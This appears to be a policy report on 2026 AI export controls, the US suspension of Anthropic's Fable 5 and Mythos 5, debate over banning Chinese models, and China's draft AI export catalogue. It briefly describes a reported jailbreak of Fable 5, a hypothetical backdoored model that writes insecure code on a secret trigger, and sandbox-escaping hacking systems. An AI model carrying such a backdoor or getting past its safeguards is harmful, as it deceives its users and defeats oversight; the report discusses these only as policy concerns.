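Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of American chips through cloud services. It had some bipartisan support but had not become law when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) appeared on 18 November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

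BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of its rule. The 90-day deadline is one weak point, since the rule does not identify which prohibition operators would violate by continuing without a licence.

BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. That rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS reads this to include chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them or remotely uses more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But many had relied on its earlier advice about cloud services, and a court may find it hard to reconcile that advice with BIS's current reading.

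Nvidia seems to have prepared for this interpretation. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that met this condition could still need a licence under the new rule. For example, Chinese customers could use 4,900 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s and stay below half, but that is more than six times the new threshold.

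### Model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first American attempt to control the export of model weights. It created a category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models and required a licence to export them to any foreign country. BIS would have denied these licences by default, except for exports to a short list of allies. The requirement extended to weights that foreign developers had trained abroad in data centres built around American chips.

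Published weights were exempt. American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, and requiring a licence would do little to control a file that anyone can download. But the exemption left a large gap. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024. When Reuters reported an early version of the plan the next month, the GlobalData analyst Josep Bori told Verdict that controlling only closed models might achieve little, because the industry was moving towards open ones.

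The government never enforced the control on weights, but it remained in the regulations after May 2025. In July 2026, the National Law Review warned that the government could revive it without notice. The November rule removed the category and the provision on foreign-trained weights. The government can still try to restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did with Anthropic in June.

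### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with stronger hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, according to the Free Press Journal. Its other models stayed available.

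The government did not publish the letter or explain it in detail. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken a model, or bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

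Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger, but its objection raises a real difficulty for any regulator. No company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a government that recalls one model over a narrow jailbreak would have grounds to recall all of them. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

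The legal basis was most likely the 2018 export act, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under the act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Tech Policy Press points out that applying export law to a hosted model was also new. The law deals with transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas people use a hosted model continuously as a service and never receive the model itself.

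Just Security also notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. In February, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March a court blocked parts of that action. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

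The government relaxed the order in two steps:

- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026).
- On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

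Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after a 19-day absence, in a more limited form. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic would pass some routine requests, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, even though the export controls on it had ended.

### What customers did next

French President Emmanuel Macron raised the suspension at a G7 summit lunch in June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that Washington's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

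The Economist reported in July that many companies had reconsidered how much they relied on a single developer and had begun trying open-weight models that they could get from several hosts or run themselves. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called the suspension a "shot across the bow".

Figures from the marketplace OpenRouter are consistent with this but don't prove it. In May, its customers used about as many tokens from leading Chinese developers as from leading American ones. In June, use of the American models grew by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would raise the Chinese share of their combined total from about half to 64%. But DeepSeek had cut its prices in May and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so Chinese models would probably have gained share anyway.

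Customers did not desert Anthropic either. In October, more businesses were still paying Anthropic than OpenAI, according to Ramp's data. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the suspension, so few companies can have built anything important on it. Another suspension could do more damage if it affects a model that customers have used for a year.

The practical lesson for customers was to have a second model ready. Companies outside the United States had particular reason to choose an open-weight model, since another American hosted model could become unavailable in the same way. Employers inside the United States might need to check the nationality of people who use AI at work, a question that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider.

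### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions and DeepSeek's peak-hour prices showed that Chinese developers are short of computing power. Chip controls are one reason for the shortage and make it harder to fix, but Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones.

Chinese models are not far behind despite the shortage. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights in November. Chinese developers got this close partly by designing models that need less computing. Many could also rent American chips in Southeast Asia and, for about a year, apparently buy them through foreign subsidiaries. Some chips reached China despite the controls. Tom's Hardware mentions that Nvidia's B300, one of the company's most advanced chips, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

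The small gap is therefore poor evidence that chip controls don't work, because nobody has seen how Chinese developers would do under controls without these openings. The November rule closes the largest legal opening, but its effects will take time to appear because existing data centres have until February to get licences, and models released in the spring may have finished most of their training by then.

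By contrast, the January rule on H200 sales may allow a Chinese company to get a licence to own the chips in China, while a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent it more than 750 of them. If BIS approves many sales to China, those chips could replace some of the computing power that Chinese companies lose abroad.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably made little difference to Chinese developers, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies. Some may have used its models through intermediaries, which the suspension would have stopped for 19 days. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, only two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

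### What access the controls cost others

The new chip licensing rules most affect organisations that want to run models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, can run on 16 H200 chips. A university in Brazil or a start-up in Jakarta would now normally need an American licence to buy those chips, whatever it plans to do with them, but an American cloud company can put the same chips in a data centre in São Paulo without a licence.

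Many customers in the five countries will find it simpler to rent servers from an American company. They could still use open-weight models, but the servers' owner would answer to the US government, so they would lose much of the independence that open weights offer.

The United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for deals involving only organisations that the United States has already approved. Holland & Knight also expects the new rule to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately. They can't qualify as "authorized" designers, so the factories that make advanced chips for them need a licence unless BIS has already approved the designer.

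Companies with Chinese investors may have trouble renting from data centres even when they are not the target of the controls. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers, and some may find it easier to turn away a Thai start-up with a large Chinese shareholder than to investigate it. The United States has also put pressure on governments by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Just before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

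## The American dispute over restricting Chinese models

In early December 2026, private companies in the United States could still legally use Chinese models. The main federal ban covered one developer, DeepSeek, and applied only to government systems. Officials had considered much broader limits since 2025, but many technology companies objected, and downloaded models are hard to take away.

### What officials considered

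Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials worked on in 2025: trade blacklisting, a security warning, liability for companies that host Chinese models, and rules to protect domestic supply chains. Colleagues who wanted lighter regulation stopped all four. Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models, and by then some of those colleagues had left the government.

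The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Sending a listed company items covered by American export rules requires a licence, which the department refuses by default, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, not the models they download from it. Americans went on using Z.ai's GLM models after the department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Axios nevertheless writes that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them.

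A US government committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Officials discussed further options in July 2026, including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites the New York Times for this. The Times also reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. None of these proposals has a published text, so any account of their reach is partly inference.

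| Measure | Whom it would bind | Would a downloaded copy escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting controlled items to the listed company | Yes |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the company | Probably, unless the user still needs a paid licence or support |
| Security warning | Nobody | Yes |
| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their contractors | No, if it is part of a government system |
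| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | Probably, if a company runs it only for itself |
| Ban on cloud companies dealing with developers | American cloud companies | Yes, on the user's own machines |
| Supply-chain rules or a ban on named models | Possibly every American company | Not legally, but officials would rarely find it |

A ban on dealing with Chinese developers would affect some models much more than others. It would forbid the agreement that most companies must sign with Moonshot to resell Kimi K3. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. An American cloud company could therefore keep selling GLM-5.2 without contacting Z.ai.

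The government may not need a ban to limit the use of Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials could create enough legal risk to make "every regulated enterprise" avoid Chinese models, but not so much that the big cloud companies would stop offering them. If they did stop, he wrote, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers" (The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*).

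### The companies' letter and Anthropic's answer

Twenty-five companies and other organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

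The letter argues on economic grounds that open weights let companies choose a model suited to each job and keep control of their data. On security, it concedes that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models create "single points of failure". Anthropic's customers had experienced one such failure in June, when they lost access to two models because of a government letter.

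The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still favour limits on Chinese models alone. Many signatories also have money at stake, since Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models on their clouds and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to releasing dangerous ones because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Guardrails and monitoring are also very difficult to apply to them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, gives an example in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026): when a developer finds a serious vulnerability in an open-weight model, users can keep running the old version.

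Amodei doesn't think this justifies banning American businesses from using Chinese models. A ban wouldn't stop criminals, he argues, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He is more worried about an authoritarian government having models more powerful than America's. A ban wouldn't prevent that either, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

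He proposes three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence could take years.

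Testing before release fits his argument because the developer can still hold the model back at that point. He acknowledges that testing Chinese models this way would require Beijing's agreement. Without it, American evaluators may get a Chinese model only when everyone else does.

### Reports of private lobbying

According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration with an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote publicly that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

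These press claims are unconfirmed, and most come from anonymous sources. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with anyone in the administration. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but Amodei's post contradicts the report if the report refers to a ban. The post is consistent with lobbying for tighter rules on chips and distillation, which he openly supports and which would also hold back his Chinese competitors. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

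### The evidence for each complaint

**Hidden flaws.** A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then write insecure code. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) raised a related worry about DeepSeek, saying its models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". As evidence, it cited critical flaws that researchers had found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Flaws in an app are weak evidence of flaws in the model's weights, which a company can run without the app. DHS's stronger point is that DeepSeek's own service sends data to China, where the government can demand it, but that doesn't apply to a copy running on an American server.

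CAISI's tests support the complaint that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government positions, but this matters far more for some tasks than for others, and users can retrain the models. Misuse is also a real danger, but foreign attackers would still have the weights if American businesses were banned from using the models.

**Distillation.** In February 2026, Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and that hundreds of fake accounts had been used to reach the model, the German broadcaster DW reports. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 22 July, he claimed to have information that Moonshot had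 used Fable's answers in developing K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

Kratsios said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and objected only to covert, large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for these distillation attacks (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

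Moonshot denied the allegations, and GZERO Media reports that several researchers doubted they were technically plausible. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of public access before it launched K3 on 16 July. That may have been enough time to train K3 on Fable's answers, since developers can do this late in the training process, but it was probably too short for Fable to be the source of most of K3's ability.

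The earlier exchanges were also a small amount of training data. If each one yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion, while training a large model from scratch takes trillions. But good answers can be much more useful per token than ordinary web text, particularly for teaching a model to write code or use tools. Distillation on this scale could therefore have improved Moonshot's models without explaining how the company built them.

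In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It also accused "many" American companies of distilling Chinese models, but named none. Outsiders can't settle the dispute until one side publishes records, such as the account logs behind Anthropic's count.

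Even if the charge against Moonshot is true, a ban on using K3 would mainly hurt Moonshot's American customers. It would reduce the company's income from them but would not prevent another campaign of fake accounts. Brockman called distillation "definitely a technical issue", which suggests that developers should do more to detect such accounts themselves.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States does not let Chinese companies buy.

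That accusation covers both buying the servers, which would have broken the export rules, and renting time on them in Thailand, which may well have been legal in July, four months before BIS restricted such rentals. Moonshot also had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Bloomberg report *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

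BIS opened an investigation into Chinese companies' access to chips, but an official said talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary (Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

No official gives protecting American developers' revenue as a reason to restrict Chinese models, but cheap Chinese models do threaten that revenue. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Opponents of a ban may also have a financial motive, since cloud companies and chipmakers earn more when customers run open-weight models. These motives are weak evidence about whether either side's claims are true, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

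### The August exemption and the DeepSeek order

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told American AI companies that the government's new testing programme would leave out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Under the voluntary programme, companies submit closed models for testing before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework says it does not restrict open models after their release.

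Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate with the US government. But the exemption was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought it could help Chinese developers, since only closed models would face the tests. The size of that advantage depends on how much the voluntary tests delay American releases.

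The exemption left open whether Americans may use Chinese models. According to the Times, the administration had shelved its plans for sanctions and trade bans after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no tough measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September.

The one broad federal ban came to light on 19 October, when DHS published an order it had reportedly issued in late July. It requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, and to remove them from their systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). There was no public sign that any of the agencies had been using DeepSeek. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of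 national security.

Farrell (2026) reports in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that DHS relied on a 2018 supply-chain security law. The law lets DHS give orders to civilian agencies and gives the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence the same power over their own. The conservative outlet Blaze Media reports in *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026) that both have banned DeepSeek too, but other coverage doesn't confirm this. The Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State had already restricted DeepSeek in 2025. New York's ban covers government devices and networks and cites censorship as well as privacy.

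The DHS order does cover downloaded copies, at least inside government systems. It applies to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could be hard to trace. For example, DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on its R1 model's answers, and a supplier may not know that its product contains a model derived from R1. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, also points to this tracking problem.

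In a July memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of Defense instructed contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with a narrow exception while a court considers the matter. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex to the Entity List, along with the data-centre operator Megaspeed and five related companies. According to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, the department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling, but it is unclear what the department had found. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Neither measure stops a private American company from running Qwen.

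### A small company under a ban

A ten-person American company that sells software to medical clinics might rent DeepSeek V4 Flash from an American host to draft routine letters. It might also retrain Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to sort patient records, and run that model on an office computer so that the records never leave the building.

If the government banned American companies from hosting Chinese models, a company using a hosted copy of V4 Flash to write letters would lose access when its host complied. Suppose the model reads a billion tokens a month and writes 200 million. That costs $126 at Doubleword's rates, while GPT-6 Luna, the closest cheap American model, would cost $200. The company could afford the extra $74, but it would also have to rewrite its instructions to the model and check the new letters for mistakes. It could no longer switch hosts while keeping the same model, and if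 enough customers were in the same position, OpenAI would have less reason to keep Luna cheap.

Making hosts liable might have nearly the same effect. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so a cautious one would drop V4 Flash or charge more for it. The clinic company might then try a cheaper host abroad, where its data could be less safe.

The Qwen model would keep working under either measure, because no outside company hosts it. A ban on using named models would make it illegal, but it would still work, and officials would be unlikely to find out. The company would probably stop using it even so, because its customers' contracts are likely to require it to obey the law and a future buyer would ask about it. It would then have to retrain an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss on the same records and test it again, which could take weeks of staff time, a lot for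 ten people. A hosted American model would be quicker to set up, but the company would have to send its records to an outside host.

If one of the clinics belongs to a federal civilian agency, a supply-chain order would already require the company to remove DeepSeek, but not Qwen, from what it supplies to that clinic. Contractors covered by such an order must look for banned products, report any they find within three business days, and file a follow-up report within ten more, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Running one model for federal customers and another for everyone else means testing every change twice, so the company may well drop DeepSeek altogether. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence private companies in this way.

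## China's draft export controls on its own models

China proposed limits on exporting its strongest AI models while Washington was arguing over whether Americans should use Chinese models. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban some exports and require licences for others. The bans and licence requirements are still a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But the ministries have required companies to register exports of the same technologies since the day of the announcement.

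### The draft and the registration duty

The draft would add to a catalogue of controlled technologies that the Commerce Ministry has revised several times since 2001. The catalogue is separate from China's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). In the official text, reproduced by IT之家, the ministry says it consulted research institutes, trade associations and major companies before publishing the draft. The public could comment until 15 November.

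Going by earlier revisions, the final version could take months and may be narrower than the draft. A draft from late 2022 became final in December 2023, and the law firm Han Kun (2024) found that the ministry had narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. The next revision was quicker. The ministry proposed controls on battery technology on 2 January, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and they were in the catalogue by July 2025.

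Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad
- lets a foreign owner take it over or gain control of it
- exports it in some other way that the ministry later specifies

Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report who is sending and receiving it, its destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The rules also cover exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Permission to use model weights is one example of such an export, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), which stresses that registering an export is different from getting a licence for it.

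ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision that came with a temporary registration system, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data on what companies export before deciding what to license. It also links the third case to Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved to Singapore.

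### What China would ban and what it would license

Six of the 23 AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the existing catalogue that companies can't export prohibited technologies under any circumstances. Companies can export restricted technologies if the government approves.

| Area | Banned | Licence needed |
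|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Large models | No separate ban | Core technology of models that meet a compute, size or ranking test |
| Hacking | Systems that write malicious code, evade defences and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Systems that help find software flaws, above set benchmarks |
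| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and other highly sensitive uses | Agents that plan, use tools or work together, above set thresholds |
| Fake content | Some systems for checking data that crosses China's borders | Other highly accurate detection systems |
| Chips and clusters | No ban | Some AI and memory chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

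Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the hacking ban covers systems with high success rates at creating and running malicious code, and at escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments). It is not clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at writing attacks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive uses. That would help a developer whose model can hack but is mostly used to write ordinary software. The developer would have a weaker case if officials looked only at test scores.

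### Compute, size or rank

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten, at the time of export, on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised skill, number of uses, safety or training efficiency.

Core technology includes a model's weights, important versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs and methods for speeding up training or use. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its training software to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights in China.

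The compute test matches a threshold that the Biden administration used in 2023 and California has since adopted. As of 20 October, the largest Chinese models were at about a fifth of that level, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites.

Kimi K3 shows why the compute test misses large Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold after

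10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 160 trillion. If it used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, 6 trillion tokens would be enough.

As of 20 October, the size test covered K3 and three other Chinese models: Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model was large enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three days later and about the same size as K3, would also be covered. A developer could stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though this could make the model less capable. Alibaba, however, announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

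The ranking test could cover many smaller models. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms but doesn't name any, and different rankings often disagree. In late November, seven Chinese models were among the ten most used on the marketplace OpenRouter. If the ministry accepted that ranking, all seven would meet the test, including a cheap DeepSeek model that is far less capable than the top models. A model's status could also change from week to week, so a company might sign a contract for an uncontrolled model that needs a licence by the time of delivery.

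The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This may matter most for the size test, since a model with 2 trillion parameters could look ordinary in a year or two.

### Training data

Two further tests depend on a model's training data. China would ban the export of models that are trained on "core data" and offered as services. Core data is data that could cause especially serious harm to political security, the economy, social order or the public interest if leaked. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need an export licence.

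The controls would apply even if the data never left China. A company that trained a small model on important data from Chinese power stations and sent the weights to a customer in Vietnam might need a licence, even if the model met none of the compute, size and rank tests. Some press accounts, including The Straits Times's, treat the data and size tests as one, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate.

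The draft has two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data are legally available to the public. The other applies if they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, as long as the company takes security precautions, the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers, and the data haven't substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. If the share is counted in tokens, a training set of 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data. The exceptions don't cover core data, and a model that qualifies for one may still need a licence because of its size.

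Outsiders would have trouble checking these tests because Chinese developers rarely publish their training data. Two models with the same number of parameters could face different rules for reasons foreign customers cannot see.

### Kimi K3 by different routes

K3 meets the size test, but Moonshot would not need a licence for every kind of foreign use. The ministry's main criterion is whether controlled technology moves from China to another country.

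| Route to foreign users | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | The model's answers | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | A reduced model | Outside the controls, but not precisely defined |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Weights that the developer still controls | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
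| Another company's servers abroad | Weights that the other company can run | Export; licence needed |
| Publication of new weights | Weights that anyone can copy | Automatic licence proposed; details unsettled |
| Weights that are already public | Nothing new | Exempt |

The draft controls restrict hosted access the least. When a programmer in Brazil uses K3 through Moonshot's API, the ministry doesn't count it as an export of the model because the programmer receives answers but never the weights. The location of the servers still matters, because Moonshot would be exporting the weights if it put a new, unpublished model on its own machines in Singapore to serve Brazilians faster, even though the ministry would not count selling the answers as an export.

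A company that lets a foreign host run its model also exports technology, even if it keeps the intellectual property. If Moonshot wanted an American cloud company to sell K3's successor before the weights became public, it would need a licence, and none of the automatic licences described so far clearly applies.

K3 should be exempt from the controls because its weights have been public since July, though foreign hosts still need Moonshot's commercial permission to resell it. The exemption would not cover unpublished software that Moonshot gave a host to make K3 run faster.

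### What is unsettled for open release

The draft exempts any banned or restricted AI technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption doesn't obviously cover publishing a model for the first time, because its weights aren't public until then.

The ministry proposes automatic licences, which it says would let companies export almost as soon as they file. These would cover open-source releases, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, manufacturing chips abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry also promises easier treatment for some exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-backed body.

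Colville asks whether automatic licensing would be "little more than extra paperwork" or a new way to control open-source AI. The answer depends on details that the ministry hasn't published, such as whether officials could delay or refuse an application. Even if officials approved every application, they would know about each release in advance and could informally ask the developer to wait. A developer with other business before the government might take such a request seriously.

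The automatic licence for open-source models probably covers any open-weight model, since Chinese state media usually use "open source" that way, but the final rules may define the term differently. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technology, so a model that fell under the hacking or core-data ban could not get one.

Meanwhile, developers have to decide whether publishing weights is an export they must register. Publication lets foreigners use technology held in China, which looks like the second case on the ministry's list, but a public release has no contract and no single recipient to name. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, and suggests this may refer to open-source releases.

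ChinaTalk also points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights while the draft was open for comment. The delay before their release was almost the same as for K3, so there is no sign that the draft led Moonshot to release them earlier or later.

### What developers have done since October

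DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly completed registration. The announcement doesn't provide for publishing the filings, so outsiders can't tell which technologies the companies listed. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, so if it registered a model, the ranking test is a likely reason, though it may have registered out of caution. Completing registration doesn't show that either company would get a licence later.

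Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private would be a larger effect, but the draft may not have caused it. The decision came a month after the announcement, and in August the company had said it would publish the previous Max model. However, no rule in force in November banned open release, and the draft proposes to make it easy. Moonshot published a model of about 2.8 trillion parameters that month under the same rules.

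Alibaba also had a good commercial reason for keeping the model's weights closed, since its cloud business earns more if customers can't run the model elsewhere. The draft may still have influenced the decision, because a large company that deals often with the government has more to lose by guessing wrong about unfinished rules. Alibaba's promise of smaller open-weight versions fits both explanations, since smaller models are less likely to meet the size test and also threaten its sales less.

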